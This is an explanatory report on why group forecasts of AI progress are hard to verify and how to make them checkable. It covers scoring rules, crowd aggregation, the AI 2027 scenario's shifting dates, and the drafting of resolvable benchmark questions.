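# Why group forecasts of AI progress are hard to check, and how to make them checkable

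## What a checkable forecast is and what a group adds

A forecast is a statement about an outcome that nobody yet knows. Public discussion of artificial intelligence relies heavily on forecasts, and many well-known ones come from groups. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. On Metaculus, a website where people enter probabilities for future events, the crowd's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most valuable work at human level) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collected both figures for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They also warned that the field lacks resolved forecasts (those whose outcome is already known) for testing its methods.

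A group forecast is any forecast made in the name of several people: a survey median, a crowd average, a team's agreed number or a jointly written story of the future. Checking one means finding out afterwards how good it was and who deserves the credit. This is fairly simple when one careful person makes the forecast, so this section starts with that case.

### One person's forecast

If an analyst writes that AI will soon transform programming, nothing that happens later can prove the forecast wrong, because the analyst hasn't defined "transform" or "soon". A checkable version needs an event that readers can recognise, a date, a source that will show whether the event happened, a probability, and a dated record that nobody can edit afterwards.

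Metaculus gives its question writers "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question, since two honest people could look at the same country in 2050 and disagree about whether it had collapsed. Its example of a better question asks what score the country will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. That question is much narrower, which is a drawback, but somebody can look up the answer. Naming the source prevents much of the disagreement. When Metaculus asked for the average number of new US unemployment claims in July 2021, the answer was 395,000 because the source reported that figure, and nobody had to argue about the state of the labour market. Forecasters call the settling of a question its resolution. The resolution criteria are the written rules for what counts as yes, no or a given value, by what date and according to which source.

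The probability has to be a number, because a vague phrase can seem right whatever happens. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates called it a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia within the year. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped to run the office, recalled in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds he meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

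The record has to include the time of each forecast as well as the number, because a 95% forecast is impressive a year ahead but worth little the evening before. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, for example, describes how the platform timestamps every forecast and averages a forecaster's score over the life of the question, so a forecast that stands for a day counts 24 times as much as one that stands for an hour. Forecasters can withdraw, but their old forecasts stay in the history.

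### Scoring it

Once a question has resolved, a scoring rule turns the probability and the outcome into a grade. A common rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. Someone who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Forecasting 50% for every event scores 0.25 each time, which is a useful baseline. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score for weather forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. His version adds the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the modern figure. Scores from different papers are directly comparable only if they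 use the same version.

Brier worried that forecasters would start "playing the system" by working out which forecast would score well instead of what the weather would do. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive because forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general definition. S(P, Q) is the score that a forecaster who believes Q expects from stating P, where higher is better. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q.

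For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. A forecaster who believes *q* and states *p* expects to score

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The forecaster cannot do anything about *q*(1 − *q*), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The rest is zero when *p* = *q* and grows with any exaggeration or timidity. For someone who believes 70%:

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
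|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. One scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, with higher scores being better. Metaculus gives the example of rolling a six on a fair die. The chance is about 17%, yet under this rule a forecaster who says 5% averages 0.80, while one who honestly says 17% averages only 0.72. Metaculus itself uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. That rule is also proper, and it is much harsher at the extremes. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if they are right and loses 2.3 if they are wrong.

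Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts this way and found that when the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. But good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts very useful. In his smaller example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing wet periods from dry ones, and would have scored 0.21 on the modern Brier scale, where lower is better. The real forecasts scored about 0.10.

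One forecast therefore proves very little. A 70% forecast is compatible with both outcomes, and a single result can easily favor the worse forecaster. In another of Metaculus' examples, a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely but announces 99% scores better than an honest one whenever the event happens, so the exaggerator will probably win on a single question but does far worse on average. Long records can also be hard to compare because, as Gneiting and Raftery stress, scores are directly comparable only on the same set of questions. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. That is far better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, but it would not show that the crowd beats a rival with 0.15, who may have answered harder questions. This report later discusses how many forecasts a fair judgment needs.

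### Five ways for a group to forecast

The oldest and simplest way to get a group forecast is a survey. An organiser puts the same questions to many people and publishes the median, or middle answer. The 2023 survey of AI researchers worked roughly like this. A survey takes little of anyone's time and reaches people who would never join a forecasting website.

People in an open crowd can keep forecasting until the question closes. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that anyone can sign up, enter a probability, revise it when news comes in and give reasons in the comments. The site then combines the standing forecasts into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a consensus graph that instead shows the mean of the most recent 40% of current forecasts. The two sites could therefore show different numbers even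 if their forecasters held identical opinions.

A deliberating team, such as the board behind the Yugoslavia estimate, argues and then tries to agree on a number or wording. Discussion does not always produce agreement. Sarma and colleagues cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) and subject experts still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of structured discussion.

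Some groups write a scenario, a dated story of how events might unfold. A prominent example is *AI 2027*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo founded a small organisation, the AI Futures Project, to produce it and recruited the superforecaster Eli Lifland, among others. A scenario contains many predictions, each of which depends on the ones before it, and it may not include a probability for any of them.

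The AI Futures Project also maintains a shared software model that turns assumptions about AI progress into dates. Each forecaster uses the same equations with their own parameters, so one model yields several forecasts. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports each forecast separately. Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. By the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's dates had become only slightly earlier, but it had also revised the model's equations, so comparing the two updates means comparing the output of two different models.

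### What a group adds to the difficulty

Groups often forecast better than most of their members, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. *The Accuracy of Individual and Group Forecasts* (Zarnowitz, 1992) compared 79 economic forecasters with the mean of their own quarterly survey between 1968 and 1979. On average, only 20% to 33% of them beat the mean, depending on the quantity being forecast. A few regular participants beat it in most respects, but Zarnowitz knew of no forecaster with a long record of superior overall accuracy.

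But a forecast's accuracy is separate from whether anyone can check it. Zarnowitz could grade everyone because they had forecast things like national output and unemployment a few quarters ahead, and official statistics later supplied the answers. A crowd's date for AGI might be just as accurate without anyone being able to tell. One person's prediction that the world will end on a particular day is very easy to check, however poor it is. Forecasting as a group makes it harder to produce a number with a single meaning and to trace that number back to the people responsible.

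Members of a group may not be answering the same question. Kent asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates what they understood by "serious possibility", a phrase in a sentence they had jointly issued. Their figures ran from 20% to 80%, according to an account by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin that Collins (2018), in *How likely is “likely”?*, reproduces. Stating the probability as a number fixes this problem, but forecasters can still interpret the event differently. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, and points out that when two diligent readers understand a question differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. Different interpretations also make the combined forecast harder to check. A checker can ask a single forecaster what they took the question to mean, but the median of a thousand forecasts may mix answers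 to several questions, and the checker can't detect this from the median alone.

The published number may also be a view that nobody holds. In an example from Metaculus, Alex says 80%, Cedar says 20%, and the site displays 50%. If the event happens, Alex has a Brier score of 0.04 and Cedar 0.64, while the crowd gets 0.25, the score of someone with no opinion at all. Yet both members had strong opinions. Medians can even break the rules of probability. Suppose exactly one of three companies will win a race, and three forecasters give them the following chances:

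| | Company A | Company B | Company C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Third forecaster | 30% | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% | 90% |

A group's combined forecasts can be inconsistent even when each member's forecasts are consistent. Metaculus, for example, tells its users that the crowd's probabilities on linked questions need not add up to 100%.

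A group may contain fewer independent opinions than it has members. Zarnowitz found that the gain from averaging depends on independent elements in the individual forecasts, and that good practitioners absorb much the same information, which improves their forecasts but also makes them more alike. If a hundred people have read the same influential essay, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent forecasters, and averaging their forecasts will not cancel out an error in the essay. On forecasting platforms, people can also copy the crowd directly, which can earn them decent scores because the crowd is usually better than its members. Metaculus therefore hides the crowd's forecast for a while after many tournament questions open, but people who forecast later can see it.

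It is hard to credit or blame individuals for a group's forecast, even when the group is small and tries to be open. The AI Futures Project's website at first showed its model's output under Lifland's parameters, with a note explaining this. Several newspapers nevertheless presented the result as Kokotajlo's view, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Some also compared the group's old modal date (the single most likely one) with new medians (the dates by which the event is as likely as not to have happened), which can differ by years even if nobody has changed their mind. The project conceded that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and it switched the default display to Kokotajlo's parameters. Readers have even less chance of tracing a crowd median to individual forecasters.

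Finally, people join and leave before the question resolves. In the Metaculus example, a third forecaster, Bailey, is at 60%, and the crowd forecast with all three is also 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it drops to 50%, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. Someone looking only at the graph would think the crowd had reacted to news. Zarnowitz had the same problem in his surveys, where the 79 forecasters had answered 23 of the 42 rounds on average and none had answered more than 37. To compare them fairly, he had to compute a separate group mean for each person, using only the rounds that person had answered. His surveys covered a little over ten years and a list of professionals. Some questions about AGI will stay open for decades, long enough for an open crowd to replace nearly all of its members. The final score would then be credited to the same crowd, even though different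 people had made the early forecasts.

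## Making sure everyone is forecasting the same thing

Two members of a group can give different dates for AGI without disagreeing. One may name the most likely year and the other the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. Or one may assume that governments will leave AI companies alone, while the other allows for a pause. If the group publishes a joint number without settling these points, nobody can check it properly later, because the members never agreed on what they were forecasting. The AI Futures Project had nearly every version of this problem with its scenario *AI 2027* and has been unusually open about it.

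### What the story's dates stood for

*AI 2027* describes, with dates, how AI might come to exceed human abilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean signed it on 3 April 2025. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the others' material in a livelier style. They wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then each later period in turn through to the ending, and then scrapped the draft and started again. In the finished story, AI speeds up AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

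The authors described these dates in different ways. On the front page they called the scenario their "best guess". In the first footnote they said that they disagreed somewhat, that their median for AGI was somewhat later than in the story, and that the story showed "something like our mode". Alexander described it to readers of Astral Codex Ten as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly a 20% chance that things would go at least that fast. Lifland later said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

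All four descriptions can be true. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team started its first draft in January 2024, and it moved to 2028 in February 2025. He explained in a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that by then it was too late to rewrite everything to happen a year later. Alexander said the team also left the story alone because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year. Lifland's median at publication was 2031. So the two forecasters whose numbers the project has documented most fully both thought AGI would probably arrive after the year in the title.

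### Mode, median and model output

An invented example shows how this can happen. The two forecasters below are writing in spring 2025, and their medians match Kokotajlo's and Lifland's.

| AGI arrives | First forecaster | Running total | Second forecaster | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2026 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 24% | 34% | 15% | 20% |
| 2028 | 18% | 52% | 12% | 32% |
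| 2029 | 11% | 63% | 9% | 41% |
| 2030 | 8% | 71% | 7% | 48% |
| 2031 | 5% | 76% | 6% | 54% |
| 2032–2035 | 10% | 86% | 14% | 68% |
| 2036–2050 | 9% | 95% | 17% | 85% |
| Later or never | 5% | 100% | 15% | 100% |

Both forecasters have 2027 as their mode, the single most likely year, but the first thinks there is a 76% chance that AGI will arrive in some other year, and the second thinks the chance is 85%. The median is the year when the running total of probability reaches 50%, which is 2028 for the first forecaster and 2031 for the second. The median is later than the mode because the distributions are skewed, since AGI cannot arrive much earlier than next year but could take decades. For the second forecaster, 2027 is also an 80th-percentile fast scenario, because the running total for that year is 20%.

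If the second forecaster quotes the mode one year and the median the next, the forecast will seem to have moved four years later. Forecasters in a group can also give the same mode while their medians are years apart.

The AI Futures Project also publishes a number that is easy to confuse with the median. Its software model has many uncertain inputs, so the team runs the model many times with randomly drawn inputs to get a distribution of arrival dates. The median of that distribution is the model's median. The team also runs the model once with every input set to its own median. It calls the result the arrival date "with median parameters" and warns that this date sometimes differs significantly from the median of the random runs.

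The gap can be large even in a tiny model. Suppose AGI needs two advances, one after the other, and each will take one, two or nine years with equal probability. The median for each advance is two years, so the model's output with median parameters is four years. But the nine equally likely combinations give totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, so the median total is ten. Reporting four years as the model's median would be wrong by six years, because a nine-year delay in either advance pushes the total to at least ten, and five of the nine combinations include one.

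A story built by always choosing the most likely next step has a similar problem. Say a project has three stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. A writer who picks the more likely duration for each stage gets a three-year project. The chance of that is only about 22%, while the chance of a five-year project, with exactly one stage delayed, is 43%. *AI 2027* avoids this problem for its headline date by defining its mode as the most likely arrival year, but readers can't assume that every scenario writer does the same.

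A forecaster may also disagree with the model. In April 2025, two versions of the team's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an earlier milestone than AGI. Lifland's own median for that milestone was 2030, because he allowed for the model being wrong or leaving things out. In January 2026, his median for the Automated Coder milestone was about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for AGI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he thought the model made the later stages too slow. The project calls these adjusted numbers "all-things-considered" forecasts.

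### How the forecasts moved, and how newspapers reported it

After complaints about confusing coverage, the project published both men's median forecasts for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
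| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When a forecast gave only a year, Lifland plotted it at the middle of that year. On that assumption, Kokotajlo's median got later by about two and a half years between publication and January 2026, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

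In December 2025 the team released a new model, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reported that it put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* correctly reported that the forecasts had moved later, but according to the AI Futures Project, they made both of the mistakes mentioned earlier when measuring the change. They compared the scenario's modal year with the new model's output under median parameters, and they mistook Lifland's parameters for Kokotajlo's. The *Post* also compared the old mode with a new median that Kokotajlo had tweeted.

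The mistake persisted after it was corrected. In October 2026, Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January. He had already moved it from 2027 eleven months earlier, and in January it was December 2030. His published record never mentions 2034, which is much closer to Lifland's median than to his.

By October the forecasts had reversed direction. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved to mid-2028 in April and then to November 2027 in August. Then METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. That is roughly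 the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

They also gave a 35–65% chance that AGI, as they use the term, would arrive before 2028. If that range spans the authors' separate figures, the person at 65% has a median before 2028 and the person at 35% has a later one, so the team doesn't share a single median.

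### The title

Critics thought the title had invited the misreadings. One, who shares the authors' fears about AI, thought it would attract attention in 2025 but lose credibility in 2027. Another worried that if 2028 came without a catastrophe, the public would take AI safety researchers about as seriously as it took the people who predicted an apocalypse in 2012. The same critic argued that more disclaimers would not have helped, because the citations, statistics and sober typography made guesses look like firm results. A third suggested a range such as "AI 2027–2047", but pointed out that even this would understate the uncertainty. Kokotajlo and Lifland each had more than a century between their 10th and 90th percentile dates for superintelligence.

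The authors replied that they had never been confident in 2027 and had stated their uncertainty several times on the site. Early in the project they had interviewed the critic who raised the point about credibility, and one author was fairly sure they would have changed the title if that critic had objected before the release. They had polled themselves on the title, and Kokotajlo had liked "What 2027 looks like", modelled on the title of his well-received 2021 post about 2026. Another author conceded that they should probably have made the uncertainty clearer, or taken the time to move the story to a later year, and said they had expected far fewer readers. In November 2025 they added a dated note to the front page explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were later.

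The authors are right that careful readers could find the disclaimers, and it would be unfair to score the authors as if they had given 2027 a 90% chance. But the critics have the stronger argument about other readers. More people see a forecast's title than any other part of it, and a year in a title looks like a prediction for that year. The newspapers' mistakes were to be expected, since the date was on the cover and the word "mode" was in a footnote. The project did the same thing again in its November 2026 update, whose full title continues "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Readers have to open the post to learn that this assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

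### Which event?

Even a clearly labelled median is of little use if people have different events in mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, listed six things that people may be timing when they discuss "timelines". They include the development of a system with particular abilities, the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the death of every human. Some of these could be years apart.

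A single forecaster's record can also mix forecasts of different events. In Lifland's history of Kokotajlo's forecasts, the entry for November 2020 comes from a statement about the "point of no return", and the one for November 2023 concerns the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. The entry for 2018 gives a median of 2070, which is Lifland's guess at what a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 implied. The project disclosed all this beside the numbers, but on a graph the points look like repeated answers to one question.

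The word "superintelligence" caused similar trouble in November 2026. The AI Futures Project uses it for AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Mowshowitz also applied it to a system that can fully automate AI research, which the project treats as an earlier milestone. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, used it for AI that matches or exceeds top experts. Tadepalli also summarized the project's 35–65% as a prediction of "superintelligence in 2027", though an author at 35% considers that outcome less likely than not.

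Tadepalli's main objection shows why the milestones need separate numbers. He argued that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research. To forecast AI that beats experts at everything, one must also assume that nothing outside AI research will slow progress. People with long timelines often dispute this assumption, because AI may need data from other fields that is slow to collect. Someone could therefore accept the project's forecast for the superhuman AI researcher but reject its forecast for AGI, and a single date for "superintelligence" would hide that disagreement.

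### Under what condition?

The least visible problem came to light in August 2026, when the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged that its authors had not been clear about whether they were forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible. Their supporting documents implied that they were allowing for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some of them had been leaving such slowdowns out. As late as January, the project had described its all-things-considered numbers as forecasts of "what will happen in the world".

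Whether a forecast assumes that nobody slows AI down can change it considerably. Suppose a forecaster thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, and gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date without one and a 10% chance with one. The overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. The forecaster's median therefore falls before the date if the question assumes no slowdown, and after it if the question allows for one. Two colleagues with identical beliefs could read the question differently and give answers on opposite sides of 50%, and neither could tell why from the numbers alone.

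The authors decided that from then on all their forecasts would assume the fastest technically feasible progress, which they considered more informative than guessing at the odds of various slowdowns. This is reasonable, since a policymaker deciding whether to slow AI down wants to know what would happen otherwise. But it makes the forecasts harder to check, because a late arrival doesn't count against them if a slowdown occurs. The group therefore has to define a slowdown in advance, or it could blame any miss on one. The November wording, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", is arguably a different condition. A recession that cut AI companies' funding would make progress slower than technically feasible without anyone slowing it deliberately.

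Critics' forecasts need the same care. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while the authors called it "likely". He also thought that companies or governments might limit the pace of AI. If his figure allows for this, part of the gap comes from the two forecasts assuming different conditions.

### A dissent that stayed on the record

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had raised the question of government action on the day the scenario came out. It had co-written the forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive, on which the rest of the story depends. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025), FutureSearch explained why it expected the developments in the story to come much later, even if they followed the same path. Real-world experiments can take weeks, months or years, and programmers need a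 lot of context about their organisation that AI may be slow to pick up. The leading company might also prefer to sell to consumers rather than devote most of its resources to AI for its own use.

The forecasters added that a longer timeline would give the US government more time to step in. They wrote that *AI 2027* had set this aside for the sake of the narrative, but that it might turn out to be the most important consideration. Their comments came sixteen months before the project stated its condition.

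FutureSearch did well to publish its disagreement at the same time as the joint work, before anyone knew who was right, and to name its four forecasters. In October 2025 it added a note that it was keeping the article as originally published, as a record of its predictions. Without the article, readers could easily assume the company supported the scenario's dates, since it is listed among the contributors.

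The dissent would be more useful with numbers, since "much later" could mean 2030 or 2045. FutureSearch also mentioned disagreements among its own forecasters without saying who held which view, so if superhuman coders arrive in 2029, readers won't be able to tell from the article alone which of the four came closest.

### Settling the question before combining the numbers

Most of this confusion would have been easy to prevent. Before anyone gives a date, the group can write down the event, the condition and the statistic, and keep them beside the number wherever it appears. For *AI 2027*, the label might have been: "most likely year for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, if nobody deliberately slows development; our medians are 2028 to 2031 or later." That wording is clumsy, but a journalist who copied it would probably have avoided the mistakes described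 above. The next section covers the harder task of defining the event precisely enough to tell whether it has happened.

Each member should then record a forecast privately before seeing a joint one, because a group that records only its final consensus can't tell how much of the agreement came from evidence and argument and how much from social influence. In January 2024, when the project's team surveyed participants at a scenario workshop, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 and Lifland reported 2038. By publication the gap had shrunk from eleven years to three. Some of this came from evidence and argument. Lifland had seen better benchmark results than he expected, and Kokotajlo had moved later partly because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague were developing. But Lifland attributed one of his own shifts, from 2038 to 2035, at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines.

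By August 2026 the project's practice had become much better. It published the following dates for the Automated Coder, all assuming the fastest technically feasible progress:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

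A joint median of January 2029 would have hidden the most interesting pattern in the table. The three forecasters nearly agree on how soon the milestone could come, with 10% dates only five months apart, but their 90% dates span forty years. One reader of the update thought that a group speaking to the public as a single body should probably have a simpler, unified message, but preferred forecasting groups to keep their variety of views. A group can do both by publishing a headline number with the individual ones directly underneath. Members who reject the headline number altogether can add a short reason, as FutureSearch did, and their own date, which FutureSearch left out.

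Finally, every revision needs a recorded date and reason, and a copy of the version it replaced. Forecasters can't rely on memory for this. When Lifland reconstructed the history of his forecasts, he had forgotten exactly why he had moved his median to 2038, and was only partly sure why he had moved it to 2035. Undated changes also waste the time of people checking the forecasts. In June 2025 the team put a revised model on its website without announcing it, while a critic was finishing a long examination of the previous version. The team later apologised.

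This kind of log should also show whether a forecast changed because the member changed their mind or because the question changed. When a group changes the condition in its question, as the project did in August, it can ask members to answer both the old and new versions for one round. The difference between a member's two answers is the effect of the new wording, and any difference between their answer to the old version and their answer in the previous round is a change of mind.

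## Writing questions about AI progress that can be settled

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes nine forecasts for the coming year and promises to grade them. Eight of the forecasts in its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) describe events, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a dispute rule for purchases made by AI agents. The last reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Lee (2026) pointed out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?") that only this forecast lacks a definition, so next year's grader will have nothing to check it against.

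Lee contrasted it with LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a human would cost. A definition can settle a question only if two strangers could apply it separately and get the same answer. LEAP's definition is much better, but a judge would still need a list of tasks and someone to test an AI on them.

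### From a claim to a question

Take the claim "AI will do a software engineer's job by 2028". The group first has to decide which version of it they care about. It could mean that AI will be able to do the work, or that companies will stop employing people to do it. Employment figures are easy to look up, but a recession could cut jobs without any help from AI, and cheaper software could create so much demand that jobs increase. Suppose the group chooses the version about ability and writes this draft:

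> Will an AI system complete 80% of the tasks in a realistic software engineering test by 2028?

The draft looks precise because it contains a percentage and a year. But someone who wanted a particular answer could probably get it.

| Wording | Loophole | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "an AI system" | A company announces a result for a system that nobody else can use | Any business can buy access by the deadline |
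| "complete" | The code passes automatic tests, but no company would use it | Engineers decide whether they would accept the code |
| "80% of the tasks" | The system tries each task 100 times and the tester keeps the best attempt | One submission per task and a spending limit |
| "a realistic test" | The tester picks an easy test, or one whose answers were in the training data | A fixed list of tasks from private code |
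| "by 2028" | The result arrives in June 2028 | An exact deadline, and a later one for publishing results |
| No source | One tester reports 75% and another 85% | A named tester and a substitute |

With these repairs, the question is much longer:

> Will an AI system pass a trial of 100 tasks that engineers at ten software companies completed in 2026, each in one to five working days, on private code? [Named evaluator] seals the list of tasks on 1 March 2027 and does not change it. A system qualifies if any business could buy access to it by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027. For each task, the system gets the request, code and tools that the engineer had. It makes one submission, without human help, and may cost no more than the engineer did. Two outside engineers decide whether they would accept the code, without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it. If they disagree, a third decides.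 The question resolves yes if the evaluator reports by 30 June 2028 that one system had at least 80 submissions accepted. It resolves no if, by that date, the evaluator has tested the newest qualifying model from each of five companies named here and none reached 80. If neither happens, [named substitute] has until 31 December 2028 to run the same trial. If the substitute doesn't finish either, the group cancels the question.

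If a question resolves "no" when nobody runs the trial that would settle it, forecasters also have to guess whether anyone will run it. A 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers tried to avoid this by asking when tasks would be "feasible", meaning that a leading lab could do them within a year if it chose to. The median researcher gave AI a 90% chance of being able to beat the best humans at the game Angry Birds within six years. Six and a half years later, no AI had publicly done it, apparently because no lab had seriously tried, so nobody can show that the forecast was right, though it may well have been.

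Small rules also help, such as specifying which answer counts when a result falls exactly between two. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, has a copy of one survey question, *What will be the best normalized score achieved*. The question's rules count a score of 0.80 towards the 0.8–1.0 range, not the one below. They also admit any AI system that operates within "realistic deployment constraints" and has no unfair advantage over the humans it competes with. That principle is sensible, but someone still has to decide what counts as "realistic" or "unfair".

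Before publishing, the group can give the question to someone who didn't help write it and ask for two scenarios. In one, AI clearly does engineers' jobs but the question resolves no. In the other, the question resolves yes but companies need as many engineers as ever. The repaired version allows both. The first could happen if the best system costs too much to qualify, and the second if a system passes every coding task but is bad at working out what customers want. The group can accept these gaps if it gives the question an accurate title, such as "Will AI handle coding tasks that take an engineer up to a week?"

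### How well-written questions still broke

A survey by AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, shows how much can go wrong within a year. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) published the questions in *AI 2025 Forecasts* with pages of notes, and they had anticipated several problems. Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, might change during the year, so they tied the question to the tasks published in August 2024. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software problems, they counted only a system's first attempt. That excluded the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for its o3 model, which came from the best of five attempts. An engineer fixing a real bug can't see the hidden tests, so they can't pick the attempt that passes them.

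For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, the survey counted the best of 128 half-hour attempts by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because all 128 together cost less than paying a human. The survey's rules on attempts differed between tests for good reasons, but a group that uses a benchmark score without checking how many attempts were allowed can easily compare a first attempt with the best of 128.

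Other problems were harder to foresee. Four questions depended on OpenAI's risk ratings, which ran from Low to Critical. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its rating system and dropped persuasion as a category, so the persuasion question never got an answer and the median forecast of 40% can't be checked.

In May the organisers expected to declare the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons ambiguous, because the new system tracked these risks differently. They eventually resolved it yes. Epoch AI, a research group that helped to write up the results, judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old standard of meaningfully helping people with basic training to create such a threat. But in July 2026 Metaculus' copy of the question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI*, still showed a 10% forecast and no resolution. Someone who forecast 10% would get a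 very poor Brier score of 0.81 under the survey's decision, and no score if the question were annulled. The organisers' decision is defensible, but the question was about what OpenAI would report, and OpenAI was no longer reporting on that scale.

The RE-Bench question was about the original seven tasks, but the score that settled it, 1.13, came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them. The missing tasks matter because maximum scores differ by task, from an estimated 1.25 to 2.53. The highest possible average is 1.82 over all seven tasks, but it could be anything from 1.54 to 2.03 over five, depending on which two are missing. The question was also about the best score AI could achieve, and Epoch AI noted that nobody had tested two strong rivals that might have done better.

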